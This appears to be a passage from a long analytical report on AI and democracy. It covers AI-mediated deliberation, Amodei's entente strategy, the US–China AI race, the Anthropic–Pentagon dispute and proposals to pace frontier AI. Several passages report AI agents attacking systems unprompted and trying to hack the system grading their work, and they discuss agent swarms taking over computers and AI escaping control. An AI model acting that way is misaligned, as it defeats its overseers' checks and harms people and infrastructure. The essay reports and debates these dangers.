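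People can also agree on a statement because it says very little. Almost everyone supports spending public money wisely, but a council can't use that agreement to decide whether to close a library. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the researcher Volpe's objection that making consensus the target may conflict with Habermas's own idea of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues reply that a good statement can include disagreement. For a council, a clear account of what residents disagree about might be more useful than a text they all approve.

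Whoever sets the question also has a lot of influence. For the Habermas Machine, a language model proposed questions and the researchers vetted them. A government might ask citizens how to cut a hospital's budget and never ask whether to cut it. Letting participants change the question would help, but officials could still ignore the answer. France's climate assembly made 149 proposals in 2020, and the government dropped or weakened many of them. Ireland's assembly on abortion led to a referendum in 2018 that changed the constitution. Neither assembly involved AI, and the difference between them was what politicians did with the results.

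AI could make open consultations much less useful, because anybody can now use it to produce thousands of plausible submissions. This was already a problem in 2017, when an American regulator received more than 22 million comments on internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Many of those comments repeated the same text, but AI can write each one differently. Inviting a random sample of citizens avoids most of this problem, because a campaign can't gain seats by sending more messages.

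Even with AI mediation, people have to spend time reading and writing. *Habermolt* (2026) explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This could include carers and shift workers who can't attend meetings, but people might also lose practice in listening to opponents and changing their minds. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their own system misses the relationships people build in person. A local assembly could use AI to summarise a thousand opinions beforehand, then have its members debate the decision face to face.

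## A lead for democracies over autocracies

Amodei's seventh premise is that democracies hold the lead in AI. Most of his political hopes depend on it, because an autocracy with the best AI could use it to control its own people and threaten other countries. In 2024 he proposed an "entente strategy" for gaining the lead, a name he took from a forthcoming RAND paper. It has five steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply of advanced chips and of the machines that make them.
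2. It builds data centres and trains new models quickly.
3. It blocks or delays its rivals' access to the same chips and machines.
4. It uses AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick.
5. It offers AI's benefits, the carrot, to more and more countries if they support its efforts to promote democracy.

Eventually, he hopes, even the coalition's worst adversaries would rather accept the offer than keep competing with a stronger opponent.

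Amodei asks only for "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)", but hopes that democracies could make it last, which might produce an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, leaving the United States and its allies without a serious rival. Two years earlier, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama had suggested that liberal democracy might be the final form of government. But the conditions of 1991 did not last. Russia returned to authoritarian rule, China grew much stronger without liberalising, and Freedom House has recorded a worldwide decline in freedom for about two decades. An AI lead might last longer if the leader could use its AI to build better AI, but that depends on the strength of this feedback loop, which is very uncertain.

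Amodei also compares his offer to Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953. The United States gave other countries nuclear technology and training if they promised to use it peacefully. The programme helped create the international agency that inspects nuclear sites, but it also spread dangerous knowledge. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied, using American heavy water. AI would be easier to control in one way, because a coalition that ran its models on its own computers could cut off a country that broke its promise, whereas a reactor stays where it is. But countries might hesitate to depend on a service that a foreign government could switch off.

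### From entente to coalition

In June 2026 Amodei expanded the strategy and proposed a coalition with common rules. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety rules for AI, harmonise drug approval, defend each other with AI, and coordinate economic policy if job losses spread across borders. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and accept safeguards like the ones he proposes for the United States. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs.

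In the 2024 version, countries had to support the promotion of democracy to join the coalition, but in the 2026 version, "less naturally aligned" countries can join if they meet the coalition's standards. The change makes it easier for the coalition to grow, but it could also let in governments that promise not to use AI for repression and still don't hold free elections.

The United States already leads a similar coalition, Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Hindustan Times lists the American partners as Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Australia. The Emirates are not a democracy, so the coalition evidently selects members for what they can supply. BISI's *US-Led Tech Supply Chain Alignment ‘Pax Silica’* notes that the European Union is not a full member, and that tensions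 over Greenland and unpredictable American policy are likely to complicate European cooperation. Amodei's coalition would need the trust of these same democracies and would require more of them than Pax Silica does.

### What has to be true

The strategy rests on five premises:

- democracies can gain a clear lead in AI;
- the lead gives them decisive power;
- they can hold it while rivals try to copy or sabotage their AI;
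- AI stays under human control during the race;
- the leading governments stay democratic and use their power to promote freedom.

These premises are in tension. A bigger lead gives rivals more reason to attack, a faster race leaves less time for safety work, and more capable AI gives a leading government more power to abuse. A democracy could therefore win the race and still fail to achieve what Amodei wants.

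### The American lead in late 2026

The best public AI models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. The real gap may be larger, since the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released.

The gap in computing is much wider. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Brookings cites an estimate that private AI investment in 2025 was about $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding.

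American export controls are part of the reason. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Democracies are well placed to do this, because only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. But in December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Amodei wants tighter controls and supports two bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH. OVERWATCH would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales.

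Many people took the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 as proof that the controls had failed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei replied that the cost of reaching a given level of AI was falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek was on this trend. He said more chips would still produce a better model at any given time. But it worried him that a Chinese company could now match the engineering of the best American ones.

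His figure also shows that extra spending is hard to turn into a long lead. Suppose a leader spends R times as much as its rival, and the cost of a given model falls by a factor of c each year for both. The rival can then afford the leader's current model after ln R / ln c years. If R is 10 and c is 4, that takes about 20 months. At the same rate of decline, a three-year lead, which Amodei thinks could be decisive, would require 64 times the rival's spending, or 1,000 times if costs fell tenfold a year. The formula assumes that the rival finds the same efficiency gains by itself. If it can copy them, the lead is shorter. The Austrian international affairs institute oiip expects the race to depend on the contest between companies that protect their best models and rivals that replicate them more cheaply.

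The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to improve their own chips. In *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026), TechNode reports that DeepSeek says Huawei chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models. Running a finished model is easier than training a new one, so this only partly gets around the controls.

Openly released Chinese models are a different problem for the entente because they weaken other countries' incentive to support it. A government can download such a model for free and run it without supporting the coalition's plan to promote democracy. Amazon released its open model Ergo on 1 December 2026 as an American alternative, but according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026), China's Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored it on two coding tests. The coalition can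 still offer the best models, along with chips and military protection, but a country that mainly wants AI for its schools and tax offices may find a free model good enough.

Democracies therefore have a lead, though it is much shorter than three years. Their advantage in computing gives them a good chance of keeping a lead for a while.

### What the lead would be worth

Amodei pictures a data centre with 100 million AI geniuses, in which 10 million could work on each of several tasks, such as military strategy, making drones and intelligence. He writes that a nation even three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

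Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that "leading in AI" is a single thing, because one country can have the best model while another has more robots, factories or engineers. A better model doesn't produce drones without minerals, components, energy and trained soldiers. Bauschard argues that a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if China could launch cyberattacks on American weapons that the United States could neither detect nor recover from.

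This is a good objection to treating a few months' lead on benchmarks as military superiority. Brookings describes China as already strong in robotics and industrial automation, so China might produce more weapons even with a somewhat worse model. The objection is weaker for the powerful AI that Amodei has in mind, which could also help design the factories. Building them would still take time, for the same reasons that physical work slows economic growth.

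The early nuclear age suggests some caution about how decisive a lead would be. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet in those years the Soviet Union took control of most of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States could have threatened to destroy Soviet cities, but it was not willing to do so for every political goal. China has nuclear weapons today, so an AI lead would give democracies decisive power over it only if the lead let them neutralise those weapons, or if China believed it could.

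### How rivals might respond

A state that fears a rival is gaining a decisive lead in AI has a reason to act before the lead becomes decisive. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Those rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and could go as far as bombing data centres. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could deter any single state from trying.

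Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. As the American lead grew, Chinese leaders could decide that they had to act soon or lose the chance. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there could also destroy the supply chain the entente depends on.

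Sabotage would be difficult. China would have to know which training run mattered, and the United States could spread the work over many sites or restart it from a saved copy. Bombing an American data centre would risk nuclear war. But Chinese leaders might accept a large risk if they believed that the alternative was permanent submission, and "eternal 1991" could sound like that to them. Amodei's offer to share the benefits is meant to reassure them, but they would have to trust a militarily superior coalition to keep its promise, and the strategy gives them little reason to.

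### Losing control during the race

The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the strategy within days of its publication. In *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), he argues that if the United States races China to human-level AI, "the only winners will be machines". He says that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people, and that racing leaves less time to find out. If control fails, he argues, it won't matter which country built the system. Instead, he wants governments to require companies to show that their AI is controllable before they release it, as aircraft and drug makers must show that their products are safe. He thinks countries could then get most of AI's benefits from what he calls tool AI.

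Amodei thinks falling behind would be worse. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he writes that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to run the same risks of losing control of AI that American companies are trying to prevent. If those projects succeeded in controlling their AI, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. He also fears that AI could make repression permanent, which might leave no later chance to correct the mistake.

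Bauschard sees a contradiction because Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but treats Chinese AI as an obedient tool of the state. This criticism is not quite fair, since Amodei mentions both possibilities for China. Amodei's contrast with careful American companies is less convincing, because the AI agents that attacked systems without being asked to belonged to an American company.

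Whether to race or proceed cautiously depends on how much racing raises the risk of losing control of AI and how much it lowers the risk of an autocracy dominating the world. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful pace carries a 10% chance of losing control and, if people keep control, a 20% chance of autocratic domination. The chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If racing cut the chance of autocratic domination to 5%, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of losing control rose to no more than about 24%, because 0.76 × 0.95 is also about 72%. Anyone who considers human extinction worse than a lasting dictatorship should accept only a smaller increase.

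Amodei and Tegmark probably disagree most about how likely racing is to end in a loss of control. Amodei has moved somewhat closer to Tegmark's position, since he now wants American companies to slow down, but only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Amodei wrote in 2024 that the entente would need close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments. His own company, Anthropic, seemed a good example. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 26 February, he writes that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. He adds that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies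 linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

By then the two sides were in open conflict. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on the military using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person. Amodei wrote that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that AI was "simply not reliable enough" for them yet.

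The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use. Fortune (2026) quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. He also said, according to Common Dreams, that no company should dictate how the military makes operational decisions.

The Pentagon and Anthropic meant different things by surveillance, so Anthropic's restrictions could matter even if the Pentagon did not want to do what it understood them to prohibit. Amodei was also worried about AI analysis of the personal data that agencies can legally buy from brokers, which permission for "any lawful use" would cover. The two sides also disagreed about who should decide how the software is used, since a general may not want to call a supplier during an operation to ask whether it will work.

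According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, to declare it a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop the restrictions. He noted that the last two threats contradicted each other, since the Pentagon would be treating Claude as both a danger and essential. Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions.

The punishment went well beyond cancelling a contract. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the measures that President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took against Anthropic on 27 February and 3 March. They designated the company a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated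 to the military. Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press reports that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance.

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had used two different laws.

| Law | Court | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal district court in California | Lin ruled the designation unlawful on 27 August |
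| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC | Three judges upheld the designation by 2–1 on 25 September; Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she also observed that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which would be odd if it feared sabotage.

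The appeals court took the Pentagon's concerns more seriously. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed similar pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

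The Pentagon began moving its classified AI work off Anthropic before the courts had finished. Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that 90% of it had moved by September, and Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon expected to move the rest within weeks. After earlier rulings in March and April split in the same way, MeriTalk explained that other agencies could still work with Anthropic, and that defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

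The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about democracy, since voters elect a president and Congress and nobody elected Amodei. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier creates uncertainty about operations if it reserves control over lawful military uses. If an AI company could veto any military action it disliked, it would hold the kind of unaccountable power that Amodei warns about. This concern would justify choosing another supplier, but not banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, which looks much more like punishment for dissent.

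The dispute is a problem for the entente strategy. Anthropic and the Trump administration both wanted the United States to lead in AI but could not agree on how the military could use it. Amodei's plan would give democratic governments military superiority, yet he would not let his own government use Claude for everything the law allowed. Current Affairs makes a broader version of this criticism, accusing him of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm an American government that invades other countries.

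He could reply that an American company was able to refuse, sue the government and win in one court, which would be almost unthinkable in China. That difference is a good reason to prefer that democracies lead. But Anthropic's refusal and court win gave people little protection from the uses it had rejected, because the military could turn to other suppliers. Only a law binding the government and every supplier could reliably rule out those uses, and Congress would have to pass it before the military came to depend on them.

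## Who decides how fast AI advances and to what end

Amodei wants AI to strengthen democracy, but a few unelected companies are deciding what to build and how quickly. Even someone who accepts all seven of his premises could object that nobody consulted the public first.

Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues made an early version of this objection in *How AI Fails Us* (2021). They argued that leading AI developers were wrong to pursue machines that act on their own and match or surpass people, and that doing so would concentrate power in a small technical elite. They wanted technology that helps many different groups of people work together.

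The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), argues that a legitimate process would start by deciding whether to build advanced AI at all, while companies ask people only how they would adjust it. Anthropic, for example, once had about 1,000 Americans help revise the principles it gives Claude, but the company decided what to do with their answers. Lovely compares Amodei to an entrepreneur who develops nuclear weapons first and is merely open to governments having a say in their use.

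Voters have occasionally decided whether a technology should go ahead. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. A vote on AI would be harder to arrange fairly, because an American decision to stop would also postpone cures for people in other countries who had no vote. But that is a reason to involve more governments in the decision rather than leave it to companies.

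### Amodei's replies

Amodei acknowledges much of the problem. When CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him in November 2025 who had elected him and Sam Altman of OpenAI, he answered that no one had, and said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". In January 2026 he listed AI companies among the groups that might use AI to seize power, and doubted that ordinary corporate governance could control the companies.

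In a reply that Lovely quotes, he also says that AI should be "governed by legitimate democratic processes". In September 2026 he told CBS that a group of elected governments might oversee AI or govern it jointly, but that this would be "the work of years". He worries that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could.

Lovely's strongest point is that if joint governance takes years and powerful AI could arrive within one or two, companies will have made the main decisions before governments are ready. Amodei sees the mismatch too. In June 2026 he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He now wants slower AI progress, partly to give governments more time.

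### Why he wants to slow down

In January Amodei called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He saw room only for a "slight moderation" if chip controls held autocracies back. However, he thought clearer evidence of danger might one day justify stronger action.

Amodei explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two developments had changed his mind by September. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident described earlier, in which the AI agents also tried to hack the system grading their work. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

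Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little. The models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so studying these dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Researchers can now observe the behaviour they need to prevent, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is plausible, but he does not say how large the risk is or how much of it the extra time would remove.

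Amodei's new position mostly applies the condition he set in 2024, that all the benefits described in "Machines of Loving Grace" depend on people handling the risks. But he has changed his strategy from wanting democracies to scale up AI quickly to thinking they can use some of their lead over China to work on safety. In the essay where he calls for slower progress, he still says AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so the extra year or two from slowing down would have to fit within that range.

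### The proposed law and Anthropic's own steps

The September plan had three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five principles. The table compares these principles with what Anthropic has done voluntarily, drawing partly on Michael Parekh's summary in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026).

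| What the law would require | What Anthropic is doing |
|---|---|
| A risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally | It publishes long risk reports, but chooses what they include |
| Testing by the government or licensed testers, with power to block releases and internal training | It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve |
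| Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's | It has begun working with them |
| A wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much more capable model can help improve future ones | It will wait 14 days |
| No training or deployment beyond certain capability levels without matching gains in safety | It has delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January |

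Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, so Anthropic could reverse them.

The waiting period would stop each model from immediately speeding up work on the next. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement or understanding. AI cannot do this yet, but he thinks it may be able to soon.

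The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude remain before people lose control, the waits add up to 84 days. By the same method, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, so only the legal version would come close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk. These figures are upper limits, because people and older models can keep working on the next system during each wait.

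The training delay is also modest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If Anthropic lost six full weeks of progress in a year, it would still advance about 77% faster than before. Amodei, however, calls six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

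Häggström wants Anthropic to stop even if its competitors continue. But if rivals are only a few months behind, stopping alone would delay the most advanced AI by only that long, unless it persuaded others to stop too. Amodei prefers a "race to the top", in which Anthropic stays competitive and its good practices spread to other companies. He admits that leading the field also speeds it up. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that spreading these practices does not justify the added speed if even Anthropic's best practices are not safe enough.

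### Evaluators, rivals and motives

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals would let the AI industry regulate itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because a government can punish the bank, whereas evaluators at Anthropic would depend on the company's permission. Many evaluators might also hope to work at Anthropic, where he has seen entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000. He thinks they could end up like the accountants who failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

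METR's finding shows that evaluators can publish useful information about a company, but not that they could stop a dangerous project. The November proposal addresses part of Karpf's objection by making evaluation compulsory and letting testers block models. Karpf was also a little unfair in September, since Amodei was already asking governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies.

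A slowdown agreed among companies could also violate competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, partly because customers could end up paying more for less. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". A speed limit set by law would not require a private agreement.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, could benefit from slower progress because it is among the leaders, and a limit on everybody might help it stay there. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks the call to slow down may be sincere but would also be strategically useful to the leading companies. Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion in November. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the training delay and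 the 14-day wait.

These are good reasons not to let Anthropic judge its own compliance, but they are not evidence that slowing down is a bad idea, because a self-interested person can be right about a danger. Whether delay is worthwhile depends on its effects, which would be much the same if a competitor had proposed it.

### What a year of delay would cost

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If powerful AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of all deaths worldwide, then a one-year delay would result in about 20 million more deaths.

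Delaying AI would also reduce income for a time. Suppose AI would raise world growth from 3% to 10% a year for ten years. A one-year delay would leave income about 6% lower throughout that decade, a total loss of about 1.1 times what the world now produces in a year. The delayed economy would then catch up, because its own decade of fast growth would end a year later.

A lasting disaster would be far worse, but delay only changes its probability. In terms of lives alone, a year's delay is justified if it reduces that probability by at least the deaths from delay divided by the deaths in the disaster. If the delay led to 20 million deaths and the disaster would kill all 8.2 billion people in the world, the required reduction would be 0.24 percentage points, or one chance in 410.

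| Deaths AI would prevent each year | Reduction needed if the disaster kills everybody | Reduction needed if it is as bad as a billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.06 points | 0.5 points |
| 20 million | 0.24 points | 2 points |
| 60 million | 0.73 points | 6 points |

Readers who consider a permanent dictatorship as bad as a billion deaths can also use the last column for that outcome. The result is similar when the loss is measured in income instead of lives. If a disaster ended all income, and growth would otherwise have returned to 3% after the fast decade, lowering the risk of disaster by about 0.5 percentage points would justify the income lost over the next 50 years. Counting the lives of future generations would make the required reduction much smaller.

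Nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everybody within ten years at above 10%. If the chance is 10% and a year of safety research removes a tenth of it, the reduction is one percentage point, which is enough for every row of the middle column. If the chance is 1% and the year removes a twentieth of it, the reduction is 0.05 points, which isn't enough for any row. Delay could also add risk. If a delay let an autocracy take the lead, and that raised the chance of an equally bad disaster by one point, the added risk would cancel the gain in the first example.

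Slowing AI might postpone fewer cures than the table suggests. If clinical trials remain the bottleneck, existing AI may already be able to find promising drugs faster than hospitals can test them. Governments could also use the delay to reform the trials.

Short delays are easier to justify. If Häggström's 84-day wait postponed all the benefits by 84 days, about 4.6 million people would die who could have lived. Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.06 percentage points would outweigh those deaths. People who think the risk from AI is substantial, as Amodei does, should therefore probably want longer waits than Anthropic has adopted.

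### Who controls Anthropic

BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) links the 14-day compromise to pressure from investors to keep pace with rivals. But investors could not simply vote for faster releases, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

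This structure could help Anthropic put safety before profit, since shareholders can't replace the leadership for doing so. Investors could still sell their shares or refuse to fund the company. The structure does nothing to make Anthropic answer to the public. When the company introduced the trust in 2023, it said trustees would elect their own successors. Voters therefore have to rely on governments to control Anthropic, and the company's lobbying affects how much power governments get.

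*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei proposed that governments should be able to block or reverse the deployment of dangerous models. Independent assessors would first have to find an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up the other three.

The November essay goes further, since it would also let testers block a company's internal training. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could pass stricter laws. Companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Stricter state laws and lawsuits could cost Anthropic money, which is some evidence against Karpf's suspicion that the company favours only rules that suit it. But only a law from Congress would settle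 what the company has to do.

An elected government could also misuse the power to block models. In the Pentagon dispute, a federal judge found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government. If the law required officials to publish their reasons for blocking a model, voters could more easily judge whether the government was protecting them or punishing a company it disliked.

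### What the public wants

Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) and found that in every one, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively.

Lovely claims that no public would choose to build AI that replaces its labour. These surveys do not establish that, because people can dislike much about AI and still want it to cure cancer. A negative view of AI also does not show whether someone would prefer Amodei's speed limits, a complete stop or the pace companies were setting before September. Pollsters could learn more by asking how long people would wait for new treatments in return for a given reduction in risk.

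Other countries might choose differently. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Many of the countries where people were more excited are poorer and have more to gain from better medicine and faster growth. They would also suffer in any global disaster, yet the companies and governments now setting the pace of AI are mostly American. Even if a coalition of rich democracies slowed AI with the consent of its own voters, most of the world could still have no say.
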